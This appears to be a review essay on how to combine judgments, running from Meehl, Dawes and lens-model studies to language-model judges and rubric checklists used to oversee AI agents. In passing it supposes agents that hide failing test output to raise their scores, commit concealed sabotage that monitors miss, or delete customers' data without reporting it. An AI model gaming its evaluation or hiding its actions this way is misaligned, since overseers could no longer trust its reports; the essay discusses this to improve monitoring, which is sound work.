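The results in the first column strongly support replacing judges with models of themselves, but those in the second are more relevant to anyone with a capable judge. Across the 27 tasks with experts, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average advantage of .01 for the model. The experts' $C$ was more than three times the overall average, which nearly made up for their noise.

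The overall average probably overstates the models' advantage too. About four fifths of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with two or three artificial cues and no other information. Where an experimental paper didn't report $C$, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that it was 0. In field studies the model's advantage was .06, compared with .10 in the laboratory. When judges had to work out the cues' values themselves, as an AI judge does when it reads a log, the advantage was about half what it was when an experimenter supplied them.

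Karelaia and Hogarth found, as Colin Camerer had in 1981, that modelling a judge helps most when the outcome is more predictable than the judge. Some of the measured unpredictability may be an artefact, since *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticises earlier reviews for not correcting properly for problems such as measurement error. In *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, Armstrong (2001) counts three studies in which this kind of modelling improved companies' production decisions.

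A model of a judge also keeps the judge's mistakes. If an AI judge gives too much credit to long answers, and length is among the cues, a regression on its verdicts will give too much credit to length every time. This bias lowers $G$ in the equation, and consistency does not raise it.

### Why rough weights work

It is tempting to conclude that experts have a sound policy and follow it badly. Dawes pointed out that this needs another comparison. If the judge's policy is valuable, a formula with the judge's weights should beat one with weights chosen at random. He and Bernard Corrigan had tried this on five sets of data, generating 10,000 random formulas for each. They put the cues on a common scale and made every cue count in the direction that they expected to predict the outcome, but otherwise left the weights to chance. The average correlations were:

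| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

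Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights overall, and equal weights did better than either in every row. The judges contributed by choosing the cues and knowing whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, but their sense of how much each cue should count added little. Equal weights beat the average random formula because averaging a great many random formulas gives roughly the equal-weight formula and cancels out the quirks of the individual formulas.

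Different weights work about equally well because they produce similar scores. For example, one formula might give double weight to the first of two cues on the same scale, and another might give double weight to the second. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two formulas' scores correlate at .80. If the cues correlate at .5, the scores correlate at about .93. Candidates who are strong on one cue then tend to be strong on the other, so it matters less which cue gets more weight.

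The lens equation gives the resulting loss of accuracy. Suppose the first formula has the ideal weights and its predictions correlate .70 with the outcome. The second formula has a $G$ of .93, so its predictions correlate .93 × .70, or .65, with the outcome. If the outcome were noisier and the first formula's predictions correlated only .30 with it, the second formula's would still correlate .28.

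A noisy outcome also makes ideal weights harder to find. Dawes advised having 15 or 20 past cases per cue before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones on new cases. He cited Howard Wainer's 1976 paper, whose title includes "It don't make no nevermind", and a 1975 analysis by Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, in which whether fitted weights do better depends on how predictable the outcome is and how the cues correlate.

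The exact weights matter little only under certain conditions. Each cue's weight must have the right sign, because a wrong sign does far more damage than a wrong size. The cues should also correlate positively, or at least not negatively. If the two cues in the example had a correlation of −.5, the formulas' scores would have a correlation of only .50, and at −.8 the scores would be uncorrelated. Equal weights can also give a dominant cue too little weight. On Libby's bankruptcy task, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, compared with 74% for the loan officers and about 78% for fitted formulas. Hogarth and Karelaia derived the conditions under which one cue will beat several in a choice between two options. The main factors include how much the cues differ in validity and how much they overlap.

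The closest test of these ideas to a checklist-based judge comes from hiring. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then combined these into an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared the overall rating with several ways of adding up the same seven numbers. Besides random weights that stayed the same for all candidates, they tried drawing new random weights for every candidate, which imitates a judge whose priorities change completely from case to case. The correlations with supervisors' later ratings of job performance were:

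| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980–88 | Company B, 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for every candidate, on average | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| One set of random weights for all candidates, on average | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best-fitting weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

A fixed set of random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of 10,000 simulated runs at Company A and in every run for both samples from Company B. The second and third rows differ only in whether the weights stay fixed, so roughly half of the available accuracy depended on consistency alone.

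It is less clear how close the psychologists came to complete inconsistency. In the earlier Company B sample, their correlation and the average for constantly changing weights are both .16, yet Yu and Kuncel also report that the changing weights beat the psychologists in only 8% of runs. Those figures don't fit together well. The best-fitting weights also were not tested on new candidates, so the figures in the bottom row are probably too high. Neither problem affects the comparison between the psychologists and equal weights, which needed no fitting.

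### Broken legs

The best-known argument for letting a judge overrule a formula is an example from Meehl, who favored formulas. In it, a formula wrongly predicts that a man with a broken leg will go to the cinema. The formula's designer had no reason to include broken legs, since they are so rare that past data would contain almost no information about them.

In the lens model, a judge's knowledge of the broken leg counts toward $C$. But a fact that matters once in 500 cases hardly changes a correlation, so a judge could be right about every broken leg and still have a $C$ close to zero.

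The standard reply is that broken legs exist, but judges see more of them than there are. Yu and Kuncel argue that real opportunities for such insight are rare, while opportunities for error are common. They also argue that a red flag often makes a compelling story, which leads people to neglect duller but more relevant information.

Suppose a formula gets 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and two of its errors are broken legs. A judge who overrules it only in those two cases raises the total to 82. If the judge also overrules it in ten ordinary cases, eight of which the formula had right, the total falls to 76. At that rate, the judge improves on the formula only by overruling it in at most about three ordinary cases for every two broken legs.

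People also notice a formula's mistakes more readily than their own. Dawes describes a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor that stopped using Goldberg's formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although as far as he and Goldberg knew, no clinician had ever done better. Dawes also argued that making exceptions to a formula is unfair. If a committee admits a student with a low score because of a special talent, it must reject somebody with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

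All of this counts every error equally, which may be wrong for overseeing AI agents. Karelaia and Hogarth note that using correlations assumes that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size and is the same in both directions. If one missed case in 500 is an agent that wipes a customer's database, a developer might accept dozens of needless reviews to catch it. The judge should then probably be able to stop a case and send it to a person, but not to approve a case that the formula rejects.

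### When a sum is the wrong shape

A judge can also beat a weighted sum without extra facts if the cues combine in a way that adding can't express. This happens less often than one might expect. The values of the ellipses in Dawes's table came from multiplying features in pairs, so how much one feature mattered depended on the others. Equal weights still reached .97 because the features were what Dawes calls conditionally monotone, meaning that a higher value on any one of them predicts a higher outcome, whatever the values of the others.

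A weighted sum can fail when one cue changes the direction of another. Suppose a rubric covers whether an agent requested permission and whether its action was risky. Requesting permission is good before a risky action and a nuisance before a trivial one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither cue alone predicts whether the agent behaved well, and every weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0 with the right verdict. A judge who understood the rule would be right every time. In the equation, $R_e$ and $R_s$ would both be 0 and $C$ would be 1, so a linear model of this judge would do no better than chance.

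A sum can account for an interaction if the judge is asked about it directly, as in "Did the agent ask permission before every risky action?" This works only if somebody thought of the interaction in advance.

Some checks should act as vetoes, so that passing every other check can't make up for failing one. Failing a check lowers a weighted score by that check's share of the total weight, so with a pass mark of 0.70, a single failure guarantees an overall fail only if the check's share is above 0.30. The two heaviest checks in the five-check example have exactly 0.30 each, so failing one of them still leaves a passing score of 0.70 if every other check passes. At most three checks can have shares above 0.30, and three would leave less than 0.10 for all the others.

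Applying the vetoes separately and adding up the rest is simpler, but vetoes magnify errors in observation. If a judge answers each check correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a faultless report has a 77% chance of passing five vetoes and a 36% chance of passing 20. In a sum, one wrong answer usually changes the score only a little.

Missing cues are awkward for a formula because it needs a rule for handling them. Suppose the coding agent's report had left out its test output. Counting the tests as failed gives 4 points out of 10, or 0.40. Leaving the check out of the calculation gives 4 out of 7, or 0.57. Leaving it out seems fairer if the output was lost by accident, but it also lets an agent with failing tests raise its score by omitting the output. A judge can ask why the output is missing, or look for other signs of whether the code works.

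Brunswik thought this ability to substitute one cue for another was central to human judgment. Karelaia and Hogarth concede that the usual lens analysis can't capture this ability because the analysis estimates a single set of weights for all cases. Their averages fit his view to some extent. The model's advantage was .11 where the cues didn't overlap and only .04 where they overlapped a lot and so gave the judge more substitutes.

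### Which premises hold for a language model

The main argument for formulas is that judges are noisy, but some of a language model's noise is easy to remove. The model normally picks each word partly at random, so it may give the same report different grades. A developer can make it pick the most probable word every time, or run it many times and average the grades. Goldberg needed 29 psychologists to pool 29 judgments, whereas a developer can run the same model 29 times. But averaging those runs can't remove errors they all share, while the psychologists had partly different biases, which averaging could reduce.

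Even a judge that always gives the same report the same grade might count tone heavily in one report and hardly at all in the next, for no good reason. Rerunning the judge would never reveal this inconsistency, which would affect accuracy just as if the weight on tone had varied at random.

It is less safe to assume that $C$ is near zero for a language model than for the psychologists in these studies. Goldberg's psychologists saw the same 11 test scores that the formula used, so they could add knowledge only by combining the scores cleverly. A model judge may read a log of several thousand lines, of which only five answers remain in a rubric. Some of the rest of the log is probably relevant, but the judge may not use it well, since irrelevant detail can affect its verdict just as easily.

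The same goes for the noise in the outcome. Dawes argued that no one could have predicted most of what his formula missed about graduate students, because it depended on things like later illness or joining a research group that fell apart. Some of what happens to an agent's code is just as unpredictable. But if the code breaks because of a line the agent changed, the explanation may be in the log. In that case, a low $R_e$ means only that the rubric contained the wrong questions, and a good judge could do much better than the formula.

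Rubric writers can usually tell whether passing a check is a good or bad sign, at least before training gives the agent a chance to reverse that relationship. They can be less sure that the checks correlate positively, because thoroughness competes with brevity, and asking permission competes with finishing quickly. Selection lowers the correlation further. If only work with a high total reaches the judge, a piece that is weak in one respect must be strong in another. Dawes noted the same pattern among admitted students. In these conditions, the choice of weights matters much more than the old results suggest.

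The checks can also correlate for a bad reason, the halo effect. If the judge bases every answer on one overall impression, all weightings will give nearly the same score, and the formula will look misleadingly robust.

We can't tell from the psychology research whether language models see too many broken legs. They can at least search every case for one, which deals with Dawes's complaint that committees look for special talents only in some applicants, but this also creates more chances for a false alarm. To find out whether a judge sees too many, a developer can have it name the decisive fact each time it departs from the formula, record its decision and the formula's, and count how often each was right once the outcomes are known.

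## Language models compared with statistical formulas on known outcomes

Researchers have now repeated the earlier comparisons between experts and formulas with a language model in place of the expert. The model reads a description of a person or a case and predicts what happened, and a formula fitted to past cases predicts the same thing. The formulas are often more complex than the ones Meehl knew. Several of these studies use XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before, and adds up their outputs. This is still mechanical aggregation, though the calculation is too complex to check by hand.

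*ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) compared 22 open language models with 11 kinds of fitted model on hospital records. The fitted models mostly won by a wide margin, and they still won with only 5% of the training data. But most of the language models were small, and the data licence ruled out closed ones such as GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

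### Life satisfaction in 64 countries

In a preregistered analysis, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) compared language models with an ordinary regression. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* used World Values Survey answers from 1,000 people in each of 64 countries. Each language model read a list of facts about a person, such as income, health, marital status, country and perceived freedom, and predicted how satisfied with life that person had said they were, from 0 to 10. The regression used the same facts and was fitted to 80% of the people and tested on the rest.

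The regression's predictions were off by 1.37 points on average. GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 70B were each off by 1.57, and Gemma 3 27B, the worst of the four models, was off by 1.80, about 31% more than the regression. Because all four models were small or are now old, the reason for the gap matters more than its size.

To find the reason, the researchers fitted a regression to each model's guesses, much as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and compared its weights with those from a regression on people's real answers. All four models gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom and exaggerated the harm done by unemployment and poor health. Three gave too much weight to education. The models also understated the differences between countries. After adjustment for individual circumstances, the countries' real averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above,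 while the models mostly placed them within half a point of it.

In the lens model, these errors lower $G$, so neither averaging nor bootstrapping would remove them. When the researchers tried to correct the errors by telling Claude 3.5 Haiku that life satisfaction is typically lower in Sub-Saharan Africa, its errors there shrank, but its predictions for Latin America also changed.

### Deaths from brain haemorrhage

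In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a harder outcome, whether intensive-care patients with a brain haemorrhage died in hospital. They compared a formula, an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 patients, with GPT-5.3 Instant, which they used through the ChatGPT website with four different prompts. Both models received the same 18 facts from admission, such as pupil reflexes and coma scores. The researchers tested them on 435 other patients, of whom 86 died.

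In the table, AUC is the chance that a patient who died got a higher risk score than one who survived, so random guessing gives 0.5. The next two columns give the results when a risk score of 0.5 or more counts as a prediction of death. The last column gives the cut-off that best balances missed deaths against false predictions of death.

| Method | AUC | Deaths predicted | Survivals predicted | Balanced cut-off |
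|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | .913 | 58.1% | 95.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT, plain prompt | .874 | 96.5% | 56.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT with example patients | .861 | 98.8% | 38.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT with step-by-step reasoning | .868 | 89.5% | 64.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT with examples and reasoning | .864 | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.74 |

GPT ranked the patients fairly well for a model not trained on these outcomes. The prompt made little difference to the ranking but a large difference to decisions at a fixed cut-off. When the prompt included example patients, GPT predicted death for 62% of the people who survived. Anyone who sets a pass mark on a judge's score therefore needs some known outcomes to choose it, and may have to move it whenever the prompt changes. Even at the balanced cut-offs, GPT was right about 75% of the time and XGBoost 83%.

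Two aspects of the study's design may have worsened GPT's performance. All the example patients had died, which could explain why the prompt containing them led to so many predictions of death. The researchers also submitted all 435 patients in one batch for each prompt, so GPT did not assess each patient separately.

### Newer models

The newest language models come much closer to matching statistical formulas. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, October 2026) used 32 prediction tasks from six American household surveys, including spending after a job loss, employment next month and expected inflation. Thirteen language models received each household's history and characteristics, along with the state of the economy. XGBoost used the same information but was trained separately for each task.

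XGBoost had the best average rank, 3.4, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 3.8, a difference within the margin of error. For amounts of money and other numbers, XGBoost's errors were 19% smaller than those of a rule that predicts no change, and Fable's were 12% smaller. The two performed about equally well on categories and probabilities. Fable nearly matched XGBoost without any training on the tasks, although Huang and colleagues tested at most 200 cases per task.

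They also found that combining repeated predictions didn't improve the proprietary models, though it should have helped if random noise had been the main problem. The remaining errors were often systematic. When asked how much of a permanent 10% rise in income they would spend or donate, the median household answered 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. Half of the unemployed people in one task were still unemployed a month later, but the same models predicted this for at least 94% of them. Some of the unemployment error comes from having to name one category. If staying unemployed is the most likely result for nearly everyone, a judge that must pick one result will pick it nearly every time.

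The newest models did much worse in a test at the payments company Visa. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) had them score 10,000 card transactions for a rare property that the company doesn't disclose. The models received hundreds of facts about each transaction, with the names written out. At the strict cut-off that Visa uses to limit false alarms, none of them caught any positive cases. Visa's production model, trained on past transactions, caught 37.5% of positive cases in a larger test.

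OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still separated the two groups to some degree, giving positive cases an average score of 0.26 and the others 0.09. That difference doesn't help if too many of the highest-scoring transactions are ordinary. The models also used few distinct scores, 266 for GPT-6 Astra and as few as 40 for others, which makes it harder to isolate a small group of the most suspicious cases. Overseers of AI agents may face a similar problem if they are looking for rare misconduct and can investigate only a few alerts.

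### Unequal information

In all these comparisons, the formula has outcomes to learn from, while the prompted model gets few or none. Holt raised the same objection in 1970 about comparisons between clinicians and formulas, and it applies more strongly here. The formulas in the Visa study had billions of past transactions to learn from. When Dou and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the same records, it caught 38.3% of positive cases and slightly outperformed the production model.

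The training data doesn't fully explain the language model's performance, however, because XGBoost had the same records and caught only 6.5%. The records contain more than 50 million different merchant names, which a language model can read but XGBoost received as code numbers. Replacing the names with arbitrary codes made the language model substantially worse.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measure what a prompted model's prior knowledge is worth in data. They find the smallest number of past cases that a formula needs to predict at least as well as the model. With GPT-4 and an American household survey, they got these lower limits:

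| Outcome | Cases for a regression | Cases for a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a home | 676 | 590 |
| Drinking alcohol | 59 | 41 |
| Hourly wage | 20 | 17 |
| Smoking | 1 | 1 |

A random forest averages many decision trees. These numbers are the lower ends of 95% confidence intervals, so the true numbers could be higher. Even so, they vary widely for one model and one survey. A developer with 100 past cases might do better with a formula for one outcome and with the model for another, and it would be hard to guess in advance which would work better.

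Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave language models and statistical formulas the same few patients as examples. The formulas were trained on 10, 20 or 50 patients, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B received the same patients' data in the prompt. The outcomes were death from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and the type of leukaemia. With 10 patients, both language models had a higher AUC than every formula on all three outcomes, and did about as well as the formulas did with 50.

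The language models' lead came from medical knowledge. When Bigan and Dufour replaced the names of the measurements with codes and put the values on a neutral scale, the models fell to the formulas' level, so they were no better at finding patterns in ten cases. Both authors work at a company in this field, and the language models they tested are old, but the coded version is a good control because it changes only what a model can recognise.

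Other studies fit this pattern less well. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) attributes a random forest's lead over the best prompted model, 58.3% to 52.1%, to about 960 labelled survey responses. On questions about the competence of political parties, the language models averaged slightly higher than the forest. In *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026), Google's Gemini scored 60% with no examples in its prompt and 80% with 15, close to a logistic regression's 84%. But the study tested Gemini on only 30 patients, so a different result for one patient would change its score by more than three percentage points.

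*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that statistical rules are bound to win such contests, almost by definition, if there are only a few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable and the winner is whoever is more accurate on average. Suppose 70% of past borrowers with a certain record repaid their loans. If the record is all anyone can see, and new borrowers resemble the old ones, no judge can reliably beat the rule that predicts repayment for all of them. A judge can do better than the rule only by knowing something that isn't in the record, and these contests mostly give the judge a table and little else.

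The results are still useful despite this objection. A developer who has thousands of relevant outcomes should use them, and the results show how much accuracy a prompted model may lose compared with a statistical formula. They are much weaker evidence about a judge that reads an agent's full log, because the useful facts there may not be in any table.

### A model's judgments as inputs to a formula

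In a mixed design, the language model reads the text and records its judgments, and a formula fitted to outcomes combines them. This makes better use of the model's ability to read. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used this design on questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for doctors and the PANCE for physician assistants. The outcome was how hard each question was for real candidates.

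They began with simple features such as the question's length and whether it had an image, then added three kinds of input from open language models. One was a direct rating of difficulty from 0 to 100. Another came from comparing each question with at least 40 others and turning the wins and losses into a scale. For the last, the models sat the exam themselves, and the researchers recorded whether they got each question right and how sure they were. They fitted the formulas on 466 USMLE and 370 PANCE questions and tested them on 201 and 158 others. The figures are correlations between the predicted and actual order of difficulty:

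| Inputs | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features | .228 | .100 |
| Simple features and ratings | .357 | .424 |
| Simple features and exam results | .379 | .403 |
| Simple features and comparisons | .425 | .450 |
| Simple features, comparisons and exam results | .447 | .480 |
| All inputs | .436 | .494 |
| One rating by Claude Opus 5, no formula | .443 | .488 |

Most of the gain came from the comparisons. Adding the other inputs raised the correlation by at most .044, which could be chance. Fitting weights may not have improved the ordering much either. On the training questions, the comparison scale from the best open judge, Gemma 4 31B, had correlations of .424 and .439 without any formula, compared with .349 and .411 for its direct ratings. Asking the judge for comparisons instead of direct ratings seems to have helped more than fitting weights to its answers.

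In the bottom row, a stronger model, Claude, matched the best formulas with a single overall rating and no outcome data, which suggests that a formula won't always improve on a verdict. On ordinary correlation, which also depends on the spacing between predictions, the formula with all inputs did better, at .443 and .492 against Claude's .397 and .399. Xiong and colleagues didn't put Claude's own ratings into a formula, so we don't know whether doing so would have improved on its verdicts.

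*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) comes closer to repeating Einhorn's study, because the same model supplies both the cues and the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 read descriptions of borrowers' credit records. When asked directly which borrowers were at risk of default, it was right 50.7% of the time, no better than a coin toss. It also wrote ten yes-or-no questions and answered them for each borrower, and a logistic regression fitted to 80% of 500 cases combined the answers. The regression was right 65.3% of the time, rising to 69.0% after Claude revised its questions in light of the regression's errors.

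Part of this gap is probably a cut-off problem like GPT's in the haemorrhage study. Claude called 77% to 85% of the borrowers at risk, so it might have done better if it had given a score and someone had adjusted the cut-off. Some of its questions also did little more than compare a number in the record with a threshold. The result is therefore better evidence for fitting to outcomes than for breaking a reading task into checks. When Butler and colleagues had Claude sort news articles by topic, a task scored against labels, its direct verdicts scored 89.7%, compared with 81.3% for the formula.

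A formula can include the overall verdict as one more cue, as Kahneman's did with the interviewers' closed-eyes score. *Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency* (2025) tried this with jewellery prices. A regression that already used a numerical summary of the text had a typical error of 0.889 on a logarithmic scale, and adding a language model's guess at the price reduced this to 0.736. The guess at a feedback score brought almost no improvement. At Visa, averaging the scores of the production model and the trained language model raised the share of positive cases caught to 45.9%, because each caught cases that the other missed.

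*LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) deliberately searches for such complementary information. A language model is given cases that an existing predictor got wrong and proposes new categories to tell them apart. It then assigns these categories to the text, which improves the predictor. A developer could improve a rubric in the same way, by collecting cases where the formula failed and asking a model which missing check would have caught them.

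### Oversight without outcomes

Every fitted formula here needed known outcomes, even if only ten. A developer may know within weeks whether an agent's code change broke something or had to be reversed, and can collect several hundred such cases. But there may be very few confirmed cases of concealed sabotage, and successful attempts are recorded as good work. A formula fitted to those records would detect the kinds of sabotage that people already catch.

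A developer in that position must choose between the judge's overall verdict and a formula with weights set by hand. The only unfitted formula in the comparisons above is Huang and colleagues' rule of predicting no change. Most language models beat this rule at predicting numbers and categories, but none beat it at predicting probabilities. The rule doesn't use a model's judgments, though, so these results don't show how well a weighted checklist would do.

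Comparing a hand-weighted checklist with the same judge's verdict would require known outcomes only for testing, since neither needs training, but it could still require many of them. With 201 test questions, Xiong and colleagues could only narrow the difference between their best USMLE formula and Claude's rating to between −.10 and +.11.

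## Whole verdicts and checklists scored against labelled answers

Researchers can compare an overall verdict with a hand-weighted checklist by running both on labelled answers. In some studies people supply the labels, and in others the researchers plant the flaws themselves. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that checklists consistently outperform models trained to output a single score. The results are much less consistent when checklists are compared with an ordinary language model that gives an overall verdict, partly because the studies don't all change the same thing.

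A developer who replaces a free verdict with a checklist and a formula makes three changes at once. The judge gets a rubric, it has to answer the checks one by one, and a fixed rule takes over the combining. Each row of this table adds one of those changes:

| Design | Judge sees a rubric | Judge answers each check | Fixed rule decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | No | No | No |
| Rubric-guided holistic verdict | Yes | No | No |
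| Separate answers, then the judge's own verdict | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checklist with a formula | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only a comparison between neighbouring rows isolates a single change. If a checklist with a formula beats a free verdict, the whole gain may come from telling the judge what to look for, which doesn't require a formula.

### What the rubric covers

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, changed the rubric while keeping the judge and the reports the same. They built 12 synthetic cloud-computing environments, each with two planted security problems. For each environment, they assembled six reports like those an AI agent might write after an inspection. Two were correct, and the other four had one flaw each: a missed problem, an invented problem, a problem attributed to the wrong resource, or an exaggerated impact. The main judge was Anthropic's Claude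 Sonnet 5.5, which was given a full inventory of the environment to compare with the report.

Without a rubric, Sonnet passed every correct report, but it also passed every report that had missed a planted problem. Two other Claude models, Haiku and Opus, passed 83% and 75% of those incomplete reports. All three judges could have found the omissions by going through the inventory. They mostly seem to have checked what the reports said without looking for omissions.

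With six hand-written checks per environment, Sonnet caught all the flawed reports and still passed 96% of the correct ones. Opus then wrote 12 checks per environment from the inventories alone. These also caught every flaw, but they passed only 4% of the correct reports. Nearly all the false failures came from checks for content that the task didn't require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Across all conditions, the pass rate for correct reports ranged from 2% to 100% depending on the rubric's content, while switching judges usually changed it by only a few points.

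Asgari and colleagues also had Sonnet read the six hand-written checks as a single paragraph and give one verdict. It passed 98% of the correct reports and again caught every flaw. So in this task, the checks themselves accounted for all of the improvement over a free verdict, and answering them separately and combining the answers by rule added nothing.

The hand-written checks had an unfair advantage, because their author knew which problems the environments contained. Shorter versions of the rubric give a better idea of what happens when the author overlooks a problem. With two of the six checks, Sonnet caught 52% of the flawed reports, and with four it caught 74%.

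Vaguer instructions leave more to the judge's discretion. Asgari and colleagues had three models give each report a general rating from 1 to 5, covering groundedness, completeness and actionability, and only a 5 counted as a pass. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%, because the models differ in how readily they give the top score. Lowering the pass mark to 4 would have let Sonnet pass 58.3% of the reports that had missed a problem.

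### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

Breaking a judgment into parts can fail to help if the judge breaks up the wrong thing. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. The judge had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partially supported. Zhang compared four designs, each of which used a single request:

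- **Splitting the candidate:** the judge lists the candidate's claims and looks for each one in the reference.
- **Splitting the reference:** the judge lists the reference's claims and looks for each one in the candidate.
- **Splitting both:** the judge makes both lists.
- **Holistic:** the judge follows a rubric that covers correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.

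The test used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two candidate answers per question, for 400 judgments per dataset. One candidate was an exact copy of the reference answer. In ASQA, whose questions can be read in several ways, and QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers, the other candidate contained half of the correct answers. In TruthfulQA, it was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception.

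On ASQA, the holistic judge was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than the judge that split the candidate. This held for all four models that Zhang tried. But splitting the reference was better still, by 12.5 to 21.25 points over holistic, for the three models that Zhang tested with it. The exact copies were easy for every design, so nearly all of the difference came from the incomplete answers. This table gives the share of them that each judge correctly labelled as partial:

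| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the candidate | 55.5% | 16% | 12.5% |
| Holistic | 70% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Splitting both | 80% | 61% | 52% |
| Splitting the reference | 95% | 87% | 74.5% |

One of the ASQA answers shows why. It gives 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, but the reference also covers the amendment's earlier passage. A judge that splits the candidate answer into claims finds only the ratification date, confirms it, and has no reason to label the answer partial. If the judge splits the reference instead, it also checks for the earlier passage and finds it missing.

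The order of the first two designs reversed on TruthfulQA because its misconceptions contradict the reference, so a judge can find them by checking the candidate's claims. Splitting the candidate was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate than holistic judging, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. On QAMPARI, the holistic judge beat the judge that split the candidate by 1.75 to 7 points, and it was so close to perfect that splitting the reference could barely improve on it.

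The result on ASQA doesn't seem to depend on the wording of one prompt. Zhang wrote three versions of the holistic prompt and three of the prompt for splitting the candidate, and tried them on 50 of the ASQA judgments. With Opus 4.6, all three splitting prompts scored 78%, including one that explicitly asked for completeness, while the holistic prompts scored between 88% and 94%.

All four designs belong in the second and third rows of the table of changes, because the judge always chose the final label itself. The requested output format put the label before the lists of claims, so a judge could have chosen a label before writing any list. Zhang scored only the labels. A fixed rule applied to the same lists, such as "partial if any reference claim is missing", might have done better or worse.

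Zhang then labelled 60 of the candidates by hand, and this changed which design looked best. The new labels differed from the original ones on nine candidates, all of them ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. Zhang had accepted these as supported, including the one about the Thirteenth Amendment. Out of 60, the judges agreed with Zhang's labels this often:

| Design | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
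|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the candidate | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Holistic | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Splitting the reference | 50 | 51 | 52 |

These gaps are tiny, and the labels come from one person who may have already seen the judges' outputs, so the results don't establish that splitting the candidate is better. They show how much the earlier ranking depended on a strict definition of completeness, because the judge that splits the reference finds omissions, and this counts against it if the labeller doesn't mind them.

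Overseers of AI agents should usually care about omissions. Every sentence in an agent's report can be accurate even if the report doesn't mention that the agent deleted a customer's files. Checking the report sentence by sentence would miss this, so the checks have to come from the log of what the agent did, or from a list of what any such report must cover.

### Asking fewer or more questions at a time

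Once the checks are fixed, it may not matter much whether the judge answers them together or separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* covers 5,003 combinations of an answer and a check, drawn from seven collections with human judgments. Three fast, inexpensive language models answered the checks one at a time, then a whole rubric at a time. The paper's main conclusions were the same either way, which suggests that halo effects were either small in these tasks or equally strong in both modes. Neither mode included an overall verdict or a formula, so the comparison doesn't test how judges should combine their answers.

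The judges shared many mistakes in both modes. The study included a specialised classifier called Jev, which picks from a fixed set of answers without writing any text. When the language models answered one check at a time, they repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, whereas independent errors would have coincided about half the time. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, Jev and the language models rated the work lower, on average, than people had. A designer who gave these judges a pass mark copied from human graders would therefore fail too much work.

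Finer questions can also make a judge worse. *DEER* (2025), a test of long research reports, measures how closely several ways of grading match experts' ratings, averaged over five judge models. Overall verdicts correlated fairly well with the experts' ratings, and so did a version that named a few broad dimensions of quality. The correlation fell when the rubric divided those dimensions into many small items. It was highest when the judges also received expert guidance for each task, pointing out things a non-expert would probably overlook. The judges also agreed with one another more when they had this guidance (.55) than when they gave overall verdicts (.46), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

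A small question can still be hard. Answering "Does the report use a suitable method?" takes about as much expertise as giving an overall grade. A judge that lacks this expertise may answer all the questions poorly, even if it is asked forty of them.

### When one failed check decides

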